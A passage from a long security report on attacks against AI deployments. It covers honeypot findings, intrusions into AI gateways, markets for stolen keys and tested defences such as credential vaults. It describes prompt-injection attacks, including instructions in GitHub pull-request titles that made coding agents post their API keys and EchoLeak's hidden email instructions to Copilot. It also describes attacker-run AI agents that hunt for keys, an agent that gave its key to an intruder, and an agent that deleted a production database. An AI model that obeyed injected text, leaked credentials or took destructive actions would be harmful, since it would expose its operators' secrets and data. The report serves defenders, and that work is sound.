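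Even results for the same product are hard to compare. Hou and colleagues found that 80% of Ollama servers answered requests in April 2025, Cisco published a figure of 18% that September, and Marr later reported that 31% of more than 5,200 servers answered a one-word prompt. These figures show no consistent trend, though Marr compares his result only with Cisco's and concludes that the problem is growing. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Hou and colleagues counted a server if it answered any of several kinds of request, and 75% listed their models while only 57% produced text. Marr's team sent its prompt to servers that had already listed a model. Servers that listed their models but then failed to reply may have been slow or short of memory rather than protected by a login.

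Figures for individual products are more useful to an operator than any total. Few public copies are open when a product requires a login from the start, as Open WebUI seems to, but a tenth or far more can be open when the product leaves the login to the operator. Studies with quite different methods show this pattern, so it is probably real, although people who choose Ollama may also differ from those who choose Open WebUI.

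None of these studies counted debug pages on AI backends, so they don't show how common the mistake that SRLabs found is. A crawl of landing pages would rarely find a debug page, because one appears only when an error occurs, and the scans tested for missing logins instead. To count debug pages, a researcher would have to cause errors on other people's servers and would receive any secrets the pages contained. This raises ethical problems that testing for a missing login mostly avoids. The researcher would also have to identify which applications were agents, since a Django error page looks much the same for an agent as for an online shop.

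## What attackers do: honeypots and records of intrusions

An open gateway harms its owner only if someone finds and uses it, and a scan cannot show whether anyone has. To find out, researchers run honeypots, decoy systems that record what visitors do, and investigators reconstruct real intrusions from logs or, occasionally, from files the attackers left exposed.

### What a honeypot can and cannot show

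A honeypot has no legitimate users, so nearly every request it receives comes from an attacker or a program that scans the whole internet. It records each request in full, including attacks that would have failed unnoticed on a real system. The operator knows when it went online, so they can measure how long strangers took to find it.

A honeypot can't show how often attacks succeed, because the operator decides how much access visitors get. It mostly attracts people looking for the program it imitates. Skilled attackers may recognize it and leave, and those who break in by phishing an employee don't encounter it.

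Operators also have to choose how realistic to make a honeypot. A decoy that runs the real software shows what intruders do once inside, but they might use it to attack someone else. Hammouchi and Lenzini prioritized safety in InferD, which imitates 14 AI services. Nine are programs that people host themselves, such as Ollama, LiteLLM and OpenClaw, and the other five are online interfaces like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. InferD contains no model, so it responds to a prompt by picking one of 40 to 60 prepared answers and changing a few details. It never runs code that a visitor submits, and the operating system blocks all new outgoing connections. However, a visitor can recognize it as a decoy by asking a question with a checkable answer, or by noticing that the replies arrive within milliseconds.

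### Eight weeks of InferD

InferD ran on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the address. InferD recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries.

Most of this traffic was not an attack in any strong sense. About 71% of the addresses sent only one request, and 64% of all requests were only for the list of models or the front page. Many of the addresses belonged to known scanning services.

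Unlike the others, three addresses sent requests that each contained a program for stealing credentials. They sent 601 of these requests, about 2.5% of the total, and targeted a LiteLLM feature that tests the connection to an MCP server before an administrator saves the settings. An MCP server can run on the same machine as LiteLLM, so the test may have to start it with a command. An attacker who can reach the feature can supply any command instead.

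InferD did not run the program, but Hammouchi and Lenzini could read its code. The program goes through the environment variables of every process on the machine, starting with LiteLLM's, and looks for about 80 variable names. It also searches for text in any of about two dozen key formats, so giving a key an inconspicuous name does little to hide it. Then it uses the server's cloud identity to request more secrets from secret managers. Moving keys out of the environment would therefore have helped only if that identity could not read them all.

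The program returns what it finds as the description of a made-up tool, inside the normal reply to the connection test, so a company that watches only for suspicious outgoing connections would see none. Three days after the first version, a longer one arrived from a different network that also supported Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes, so somebody was still developing the program. Requests from all three addresses used the same unusual string to identify their software, but Hammouchi and Lenzini do not conclude that one person was behind them.

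The researchers had also planted fake credentials in InferD, and nobody used any. They had not put the credentials anywhere thieves collect them, so the result is little evidence of what thieves do. The researchers describe the whole deployment as a check that the instrument works, and three addresses seen from one server aren't enough to estimate how common such attacks are.

Thieves who did obtain planted credentials used them almost at once. The website ai.rud.is (2026) describes temporary Amazon credentials that a thief tried on one of Amazon's AI models ten seconds after they were created. The thief made 19 attempts from the machine used to steal them, all of which Amazon refused. Five days later, someone else tested stolen credentials to see how many emails and text messages the account could send. One operator searched for files that included the settings of Claude Desktop and the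 coding tools Cursor and Aider, where developers' AI keys are often stored. ai.rud.is concludes from this that AI keys are now as much a target as Amazon credentials.

### Wiz's 90 days of decoys

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers honeypots for LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, the database ChromaDB, Ollama and other services. Intruders could get further on these honeypots than on InferD, so Wiz could also watch what they did after breaking in. Wiz groups the attacks into three patterns.

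In one case, attackers exploited MCP features in LiteLLM. They used the login bug that Wiz had discovered earlier that year, which made the gateway accept any token, even a single letter. They also used the connection test that InferD's visitors had tried, in this case to install a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's hardware. The miner sent back a valid MCP reply, so the test appeared to succeed, then deleted its files and kept running in memory.

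Attackers also used prompt injection. They could not see the result of the instructions they sent to agents, so they waited for a signal that an agent had carried them out.

The last pattern was a search for credentials by people who knew the software well. Intruders on an ordinary web server copy password files and cloud keys from their usual places. On the LiteLLM decoys, intruders checked LiteLLM's own configuration files and also ran a command that tried to read the gateway's master key through LiteLLM's code, using the name of its internal variable. Wiz says they did this because the key was in memory and not in any file. However, the command Wiz published starts a new Python process with its own memory, so it may well have returned nothing from the running gateway, and Wiz does not report that it worked.

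Some attackers did not need to search because the decoys still had the example master key, which Shriki's scan had also found on real gateways. They used the key to ask the model for its name. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on. One intruder on the Langflow decoy hid a cryptocurrency-mining program in a folder named like the one Claude Code creates, where an administrator might overlook it.

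Wiz does not report the number of attacks or attackers for any of the three patterns, or how soon the first attack came. Its report is useful for understanding the methods, but the order of the patterns is not a ranking.

### Agents that hunted for keys

In the fall of 2026, Amazon's honeypots recorded the working notes of the attackers' software. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, published the findings on November 13 in *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents*.

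ARTEX is an open-source program in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorized security tests and took it down in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). ARTEX has no model of its own, so its user must connect it to one. Between October 3 and November 5, some of Amazon's decoys imitated the endpoints of model providers, and attackers connected their agents to these decoys.

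A model does not retain earlier requests, so an agent must resend its instructions and history with each new one. Every request to the decoys therefore contained the attackers' system prompts, the tools their agents had used and the results so far. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), a guide for small teams that summarizes Amazon's post, reports that these records covered hundreds of targets.

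One campaign targeted keys for AI models. The agents looked for exposed gateways such as LiteLLM and One API, and for agent builders and chat programs such as Dify, Langflow and Open WebUI. They extracted the model providers' keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents then used models from that pool to run further searches, which the earlier victims paid for.

The agents graded each find. A lead was level 1, a key that had made a successful call was level 2, and a find that brought a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend, was level 3. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value, presumably because owners would have revoked them or other thieves would have used them up. Demir and colleagues' crawl suggests that this rule discards many keys that still work.

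The attackers used ordinary methods. Amazon lists management pages without a login, installations the owner had never finished setting up, default passwords, LiteLLM's example master key and a few known software flaws. It also lists secrets in JavaScript files, source maps, debug pages and environment files. This is the most direct evidence that attackers search AI systems in particular for the mistakes in the SRLabs case. Digital Matters does not report how many keys came from each source, so debug pages may have supplied many or none.

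The records have other limits. They contain what the agents believed they had found, and an agent can be mistaken, though a key at level 2 had at least worked once. The decoys could also catch only attackers who ran their agents on model access they had picked up somewhere. Others simply pay. The FBI reports that the most common models on the ARTEX systems examined so far are cheap Chinese ones, mainly DeepSeek's, so stolen keys are a convenience for these attackers and probably not a necessity. (Attackers make the same mistakes as everyone else: by early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet.)

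Amazon published another decoy result on December 3. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company set up a fake MCP server with a tool that appeared to hand out cloud credentials. An AI agent requested the list of tools and picked out that one within 348 milliseconds. It tested the fake credentials within ten seconds, and over the next 12.7 minutes it made 94 moves without a typing error, including steps to keep its access. This was one visit, which Amazon presumably chose because it was striking, but it indicates how quickly such an agent may attack an MCP server without a login after connecting to it.

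McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, wrote on November 23 that successful attacks by AI agents had grown explosively in the preceding weeks. Their employer, Wiz, had already linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms to the same trend. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs that an intruder is an AI agent. ("Super Intelligence" here just means AI.)

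### A gateway's environment, read from inside

The attacks seen on decoys also happen to real companies. Microsoft (2026) described three intrusions in August, without naming the victims. The first was into a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft is highly confident that the intruder got in through the gateway's exposed interface. It thinks the intruder probably combined two known flaws, one that weakened the login check and one in the same connection test that attackers had tried on the decoys.

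The intruder's commands then ran inside the gateway's process. They first read its environment variables and picked out the provider keys, master key, database address, tokens and passwords. They tried three programs for sending the results out, in case the server lacked one or a firewall blocked it.

The intruder then used the database login from the environment to open the gateway's database and copy two tables. One held each model's settings, which can include providers' keys, and the other held the virtual keys the gateway had issued to applications.

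The intruder also prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency, removed other miners' programs and added a login key so they could return. Mining is a crude use for a server that holds the keys to several model providers. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes another LiteLLM gateway, with access to Amazon's models, that intruders also used for mining. Some of these intruders may attack any server they can, whether or not it is an AI gateway.

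In Microsoft's second case, however, an intruder altered RAGFlow, a program that answers questions from a company's documents, so that it secretly copied each provider key as a user entered it. An owner who noticed strange charges and replaced the key would have given the intruder the new one too. A new key is safe only after the owner has removed the altered code.

The third target was Kestra, which runs automated workflows. The intruder apparently got past its login through a known flaw, then asked the server's container software for the environment variables of every other program on the machine. A flaw in one program thus exposed the secrets of the others, even if they were properly configured.

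Microsoft does not report how many keys the intruders took or whether anyone used them. It also sells the monitoring products it recommends in the post. But the account is detailed, and its first case agrees with independent records from Wiz and from Hammouchi and Lenzini.

### An attacker's own server

The most complete record of what attackers steal comes from a server that one of them left open. *Bissa Scanner Exposed*, published in April 2026 by The DFIR Report, a group that investigates intrusions, analyzes more than 13,000 files from that server.

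The operator mainly exploited React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework that lets a stranger run code on the server. An automated scanner tried it on millions of targets and succeeded more than 900 times. After each success, the scanner searched the victim's server for `.env` files, cloud credentials, database access and cryptocurrency wallets, then sent the operator a one-line summary by chat message. The operator could then choose which victims to pursue further, mostly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail.

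An online archive belonging to the same operation held `.env` files under more than 30,000 distinct names, all from 12 days in April. It had over 65,000 entries because the scanner had uploaded many files more than once. Neither number is a count of victims. If all the files came from the roughly 900 confirmed break-ins, there would be an average of more than 30 per break-in. A server with many projects could hold that many, but the average seems high, so some files may have come from other sources.

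Keys for AI providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, were the largest category of credentials. The others included keys for cloud services, payments, email and databases. The victims ran a vulnerable web framework and, as far as the files show, were not chosen for running AI agents. Their `.env` files happened to contain AI keys, which suggests that such keys have become common in ordinary web applications.

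Some victims lost more than keys. The server held bank data, tax records and social security numbers belonging to clients of a tax advice firm, and investigators found direct evidence of the scanner's attack on that firm. The server also held financial and payroll records from two other companies, but investigators could not establish how the intruder had got into their systems.

The attacker used Claude Code to understand the scanner's code, work out why it missed some targets and improve it. They also ran OpenClaw on the same machine, and left the agents' logs on a server that anyone could read.

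### What happens to a stolen key

A thief can sell a working key, use it or do both. Techzine describes a campaign, which the security company Pillar Security calls Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which three linked parties divided the work. One searched for exposed model endpoints and MCP servers, another tested whether they worked, and a marketplace sold discounted access to more than 30 model providers. Pillar's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. This count is not directly comparable with InferD's 24,192 requests in eight weeks, most of which were harmless, because sessions and requests are different units and the decoys differed.

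*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security company Bitsight on 16 criminal forums. One reseller there charged $0.053 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to a GLM model, 95% below the official price of $1.12. A seller who pays nothing for access could easily offer that discount, but Pogorelec does not say that this reseller's supply was stolen.

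Buyers use the models for different purposes. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that in an earlier honeypot study by the company Permiso, hijackers ran chatbots for sexual roleplay on a cloud account they had taken over. The owner of such an account pays for the chatbots and may also have to explain the rule violations to the provider.

Attackers also use stolen AI access for further hacking. Bitsight found a seller offering an automated attack tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys. The buyer enters the keys, a budget and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the scans. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* describes a case from the security company Zenity in which an intruder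 installed such a tool on a captured AI system and aimed it at a working online shop. Together with Amazon's records, these are three separate reports of attackers using stolen AI access to run new attacks.

General cloud credentials can also give attackers access to AI models. Martin reports that the attacker behind the poisoned LiteLLM release in October 2026 began trying the stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models each account could use.

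### METR's $600,000 key

The theft of METR's key in March 2026 is the best-documented example of the harm. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, with an AI-written app that was supposed to require a Google login. The login check was fail-open, meaning it let everyone in when it stopped working. If it had locked everyone out, the researcher would have noticed at once. Instead, the app was open to the internet for several days.

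The attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent supplied it. This involved the model but hardly any trickery, because the attacker made a plain request through an interface meant for the agent's owner. A failed login check let the attacker use that interface. The attacker also added a login key to the server to be able to return.

We know how the key left the server, but how the attacker found the server is less certain. Based on its own analysis, METR suspects that the attacker searched public records of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

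Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that money, but its key also had no spending limit and there was no bill to check. Its staff were also used to heavy traffic and odd errors from large evaluations, and not all of them could see requests the provider had rejected on the usage dashboard. A company with a monthly budget on its key would probably have lost much less, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical loss.

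The attackers who failed to reach METR's internal data that May seem to have wanted money, and they used AI agents for much of the probing. The endpoint that METR had exposed contained a bug that could have given them access to unpublished evaluation data, but they apparently missed it. METR took the endpoint offline as a precaution, then put it back online without noticing the bug. An independent researcher later found the bug and reported it for a reward.

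### How quickly attackers act

The published times measure different intervals. Besides the cases above, the table includes *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026), which reconstructs an intrusion into a company's model servers that began with a malicious software package.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Decoy goes online | First probe | Hours |
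| METR | Login check fails | Attacker gets in | Several days at most |
| Expert Insights | LiteLLM's developers fix a flaw | Hundreds of attempts to exploit it | Same day |
| FBI | Attacker picks a target | Privileged access | Under three hours in some cases |
| Sharma and Sedai | Malicious package arrives | Stolen credentials leave the company's servers | 86 seconds |
| Martin | Poisoned release goes online | Attacker tests stolen cloud credentials | About 4.5 hours |
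| ai.rud.is | Amazon credentials created | First attempt to use a model | 10 seconds |

Only the first two rows start with the exposure, and the first ends with a probe that was probably harmless. Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how long it takes for an agent's exposed backend to come under serious attack. That time surely depends on the product, since attackers look for LiteLLM by name but would have to find a company's own assistant some other way.

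The time from theft to use is better established and ranges from seconds to hours. Demir and colleagues found that owners take much longer to revoke exposed keys.

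## Comparison with attacks on the model

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and operators add their own rules in the system prompt, so an employee who asks the company assistant for a colleague's conversations should get a refusal. But the refusal is only text that the model writes. The database that stores the conversations returns them to any program that logs in with the right password.

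In the SRLabs case, no step between the debug page and the employee directory involved the model. Django generated the debug page, the admin panel checked a password, and Microsoft Graph checked a token. Even a model that refused every improper request would not have blocked any of these steps.

A thief who uses a stolen API key still faces any refusals the developer trained into the model, but not the operator's own rules. The operator's backend adds those rules in the system prompt, and the thief's requests bypass that backend.

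Some break-ins are harder to classify. METR's agent gave its API key to an intruder who asked for it. A more cautious model might have refused, but the agent had little reason to, because the login check that should have identified the user had failed. A model can usually identify its user only from what the backend puts in the request.

### How a conventional flaw reaches the model

A leaked system prompt can help with a later attack on the model. For example, Rehme and colleagues mention the rule "never output raw database entries", which also reveals that the model has access to such entries.

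OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, lists this problem as "hidden context exposure" in its *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security company, the entry also covers tool descriptions and any other text that the model receives but the user does not see. OWASP treats the exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks more effective, because an attacker who knows the model's rules and tools can write a more precise injection and choose which actions to trigger.

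A debug page is a good source for the prompt because it shows the exact text. Someone who extracts the prompt through the chat window cannot be sure that the model did not make up part of it. It is less clear how much having the exact text helps an attacker. Rehme and colleagues had their target's full prompt but do not report trying an injection with it.

An intruder who can edit an assistant's stored prompt can change its behavior without using prompt injection. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing vendor promptfoo, explains that if prompts, routing rules and retrieval settings are ordinary database records, anyone who can write to the database can change the assistant's behavior without releasing new code. A company that reviews every code change could therefore miss the edit.

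In a prompt injection, the attacker's text competes with the operator's instructions, and the model may ignore the injected text. An altered system prompt replaces those instructions, and the model cannot detect that the operator did not write it. The model's trained refusals might still block a blatant change, but probably not an instruction to favor one supplier or to leave a known risk out of every summary.

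Records other than the prompt also affect the assistant's answers. D'Angelo points out that editing the retrieval data changes which documents the assistant reads, and that a permissions flaw could put another employee's history into an answer that looks normal.

Such tampering can be hard to trace. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, examine a case in GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent whose document collection contained a poisoned file. The agent's report on whether Nvidia's stock price was rising contained false information, while its other reports were correct. The log recorded the question, the research plan and the web pages the agent had read, which ruled out a hallucination or an altered web page. But it did not record which function had loaded which file, so the false text might have entered at any of 1,518 places in the code,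 and checking them by hand would have taken hours. If an attacker edits a document outside the application, the application's logs may show only when the agent later reads it.

### How prompt injection reaches credentials

Attackers can also steal a key through prompt injection. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University published an attack they called Comment and Control. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that it affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when, for example, someone proposes a change to a project's code.

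The agent reads the title of such a proposal, which is called a pull request. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that Guan typed an instruction into the title and that Anthropic's agent then posted its own API key as a comment. According to SecurityWeek, the title could make the agent run commands, extract credentials and present them as a security finding. The attack on Google's agent used the title and comments of an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, and also exposed a complete key.

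The attack needed no exposed page or missing login, since reading pull requests was the agent's job. The attacker needed no server, because they could send the instruction and receive the key through GitHub. Conventional configuration still affected the outcome. By default, GitHub Actions withholds secrets from at least some outsiders' pull requests, so a project's setup helped determine whether an outsider could reach a key. The agent could also leak its key only because the commands it ran could read that key. MITRE's warning about environment variables describes the same exposure.

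### Does severity favor the conventional flaw?

According to Rehme and colleagues, the worst flaws in deployed AI assistants are often unrelated to prompt injection. Their own case supports this well. An injected instruction normally runs with the agent's current rights, which may be those of one user, but the administrator's password gave access to every user's conversations and files, and to the assistant's settings.

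D'Angelo reads the Lilli break-in the same way, as an application-security failure that reached an AI system. He thinks the AI mattered because it increased what an intruder could do after breaking in. Promptfoo's products include tests for prompt injection, so he had no obvious commercial reason to play down attacks on the model. But he relies on public statements by CodeWall and McKinsey, and notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used. His article therefore adds no new evidence that the break-in happened as described.

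A study of source code also seems to support the claim. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 43 agents from public GitHub repositories, looking for paths along which an attacker's data could reach a dangerous function or a secret could leave the program. It found 107 paths to code execution and 16 that exposed credentials, and rated both groups critical. It also found 1,692 paths for prompt injection through material the agent reads, and generally rated these one level lower.

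However, these categories partly describe the damage and not the way in. Santra and colleagues built working exploits for six of the critical findings. Four appear to depend on text that the model processes. In one, a poisoned search result made an agent run the attacker's code, which is a prompt injection by any ordinary definition. The other two used tampered data files that ran code when the program started, before the model had made any decision. Those are purely conventional, but the attacker first had to be able to write files where the agent would load them. Among these six, then, the flaws open to an outsider went through the model. (The analysis covered source code and not live deployments, so it could not have found a debug page that somebody had left on.)

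### A flaw without a complete repair

The strongest reason to worry more about prompt injection than about conventional flaws is that nobody can fully fix it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and values apart. But a model receives everything as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between an instruction and a document that contains one.

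Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to give it less authority and try to detect attacks. These measures make injection harder, but David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent it as developers can prevent SQL injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He considers a model inherently confusable, unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which developers can fix. Operators should therefore assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. If the agent has broad access, this makes an injected instruction much closer in severity to a stolen password.

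Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that he had at first thought prompt injection was comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid. He said this had turned out to be false.

McKinsey could fix the flaw in Lilli within hours of learning about it, and the company in the SRLabs case could turn off debug mode and change a password. Even if an operator had made none of these mistakes, its assistant would still read text from strangers, which can be used to attack the model.

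EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is an example of an attack on the model. Copilot answers questions using a company's email and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential data in the address of an image, which the employee's browser then requested automatically. The attack did not require the customer to misconfigure anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a potential severity of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own servers. It said that no customers had been affected.

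Models differ greatly in how well they resist instructions from untrusted sources. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran five models in them. In the 43 replications where such an instruction was the cause, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 0% of sessions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%. Researchers had already published most of the attacks, and developers may have trained their models against them, so the 0% result does not show that attacks with new wording would fail.

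### Incident counts by cause

Several groups have tried to sort AI incidents by cause, and at first their results seem to contradict each other.

OWASP used incident data for the first time in the 2026 edition of its list. It collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. A vote by practitioners still counted for three quarters of the ranking. Prompt injection came first, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have reached the top ten on the incident data alone.

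OWASP attributes the gap to defensive effort: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true, and the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits it. But the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection because they had easier ways in. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defenses are working. On that reading, either a high or a low count would justify ranking injection first, so the data could not test the ranking.

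The list is not much help with SRLabs' claim either. It ranks the risks of language model applications and has no separate entry for a debug page or a missing login. Its second entry, sensitive information disclosure, is broad enough to include both a database password on an error page and a chatbot that repeats a customer's data.

Another OWASP report, on agents, from June 2026, found that prompt injection is relevant to six of ten categories of agent risk, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) bases its headline on this finding. But the finding counts categories, so it doesn't show how many incidents involved prompt injection. The article's opening example is a backdoored release of LiteLLM from March 2026, before the one in October. The attacker published it with a token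 stolen through another project's compromised GitHub Actions setup, which as described was a conventional supply-chain attack.

Wang and colleagues cataloged 199 agent incidents, of which 82 (41%) came from untrusted instructions, more than from any other cause. But most of these were demonstrations. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had shown on released products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm in practice. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker.

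Many of those 62 began with a configuration that would worry a security reviewer anyway. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database, which was used for both development and the live site. When Wang and colleagues recreated the incident, models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions by running the tests, but in none of 15 sessions where the tests had a separate database. An agent with production credentials can therefore cause the same damage as an intruder who stole them, even when no one attacks it.

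The figure of two in 72 probably understates prompt injection, because a company notices a deleted database at once but may never notice that an agent copied a file to a stranger. The catalog's criteria also exclude almost all conventional break-ins. It includes an incident only if an action the agent chose caused the harm, and it excludes those caused by the vendor's own infrastructure, so neither the SRLabs case nor Lilli would qualify.

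These counts therefore don't show which kind of flaw does more damage. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that research on attacks against AI is extensive while documented incidents in real use are relatively few. A fair comparison would require collecting break-ins at AI deployments, whatever their cause, and recording how each attacker got in and what the victim lost. Until then, SRLabs' claim is reasonable as long as it keeps the word "often". The known break-ins show that conventional flaws can expose a whole assistant and the accounts behind it, but they do not show that prompt injection is the smaller risk for a company that has already fixed those flaws.

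## Which remedies have been tested

Most of the advice for preventing these break-ins is old: turn off debug mode, require a login, and keep secrets away from programs that don't need them. Hardly anyone has measured how much each step helps. For most of the controls that could have stopped the SRLabs researchers, the only evidence is reasoning about how the software works. One vendor has tested its own credential vault. Several groups have measured how well AI agents find security flaws, but not whether owners who use such agents have fewer break-ins.

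### Breaking the SRLabs chain

The company in the SRLabs case had several chances to stop the researchers. The table shows what an intruder could still have done if the company had applied only one of the controls.

| Weak point | Control | What an intruder could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Debug page open to anyone | Debug mode off | Guess the administrator's password |
| Password in the environment | Remove it after setup | Guess it, and read the system prompt on the debug page |
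| Admin panel open to the internet | Company network only, with a second factor | Read the system prompt and other settings on the debug page |
| Tokens visible in the panel | Encrypt them and leave them off the page | Read every conversation and change the assistant |
| Tokens still valid | Shorter lifetime | Wait for the next employee to log in |
| Access to the whole directory | `User.Read` only | Read the profile of each employee whose token they held |

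Turning off debug mode would have blocked the route the researchers took, but it probably would have only delayed them, because the password was so easy to guess.

Removing the password from the environment would have had the same weakness, but it is easy to do because Django needs only a hash of the password once the account exists. Credentials for outside services are harder to remove.

Restricting access to the admin panel would have prevented the most damage, because the conversations, files, assistant settings and Microsoft tokens were all behind its login. If the panel had been reachable only from the company's network and had required a code from a phone, a leaked or guessed password would not have been enough to get in. The debug page would still have been dangerous, since a database login on it could have let an intruder bypass the panel. Django's checklist therefore advises operators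 to let database servers accept connections only from their application servers. A safer admin panel would not have helped in the McKinsey, BCG and Moltbook cases, because strangers got the data without going through one.

Encrypting the tokens would have done little if the admin page decrypted them for display, so leaving them off the page is the more important fix. Shorter token lifetimes would only have delayed an intruder who could keep returning to the panel.

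Narrower scopes are the only control in the table that limits the damage once someone has a working token. However, with `User.Read` alone, the assistant could not have used these tokens to look up colleagues. This control therefore takes a feature away from users, while the others mostly require some work from the operator.

Rehme and colleagues report that the company fixed the flaws, but they do not say which controls it chose. They also do not describe a second test, so even this case provides no evidence of how well the repairs work.

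### A vault that keeps keys from the agent

Kenney and colleagues tested a design in which the agent can use a credential without ever having it. The product they tested, Corvic Security Vault, is made by their employer, Corvic AI.

The vault has a record, called a connector, for each outside service. An agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to GitHub, for example, a trusted part of the platform outside the sandbox adds the GitHub token. It is supposed to add the token only to requests to the address stored in the connector. The code therefore never sees the token, and an attacker who makes the agent send a request to another server should not receive the token.

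On September 27, 2026, the researchers ran two experiments in the sandbox, one with a connector to GitHub and the other with a connector to FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They decided in advance which result of each probe would count as secure.

Probes found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in the file where Linux exposes a process's starting environment, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Other probes sent requests to three websites that repeat whatever they receive, and the replies contained no credentials. OpenAI's interface rejected a request for lack of a login, even while the GitHub connector was attached. The addresses where cloud servers get their temporary credentials did not respond.

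A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code supplied no token. This result is essential because a vault that never supplied credentials would pass all the other tests.

All 16 probes that the researchers counted gave the secure result. But the request to FRED failed because FRED expects the key in the web address and the connector was set up to send it in a header. Kenney and colleagues report this as a malfunction that leaked nothing. They scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so the failure does not seem to be among the 16. It still weakens the evidence from the FRED experiment, because the absence of a leak means less if the vault never successfully used the key. The positive result therefore depends on a single working connector.

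The researchers did not run the same probes on an agent with its keys in environment variables, though the result would have been fairly predictable. The attacks they did not try are a bigger gap. They did not test whether a service could redirect a request and its token to another server, or whether an attacker could capture an OAuth token during renewal. They also did not test DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the server behind a domain name after a program has checked it, or examine how the vault encrypts its keys and separates its customers.

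The vault does not stop an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. If a prompt injection causes the agent to delete a repository, the vault adds the token to that request like any other. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding a vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a key pasted into a prompt and from 25 to 12 for prompt injection through material the agent reads, but only from 20 to 15 for a connector with too many permissions. These scores are the researchers' judgments about their employer's product, though the small reduction for permissions makes them more credible. The researchers recommend narrow scopes, a check outside the model on what each request does, and human approval for actions such as deletions and payments.

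This vault would have helped less in the SRLabs case than one would expect from its test results. It supplies credentials for requests that leave the application, so it would not have covered the administrator's password, which gave people access to the application. The experiments tested only what code in the sandbox could see, but the Microsoft tokens leaked through an admin page. A vault would have protected those tokens only if the company had also removed them from the assistant's database.

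### What an intruder can use after taking over the server

A server has to prove its identity to a vault before using the credentials inside. An intruder who controls the server can usually do the same. The InferD honeypot recorded a credential-stealing program that used the server's cloud identity to request keys from secret managers.

What the intruder gains from this depends on the vault. An ordinary secret manager returns the key, which the intruder can copy and use from anywhere. A vault like Corvic's attaches the key to outgoing requests without revealing it, so an intruder confined to the sandbox can misuse the connected services but should lose access once the owner removes the intruder from the sandbox. This protection fails if the intruder takes over the part of the platform that attaches the keys.

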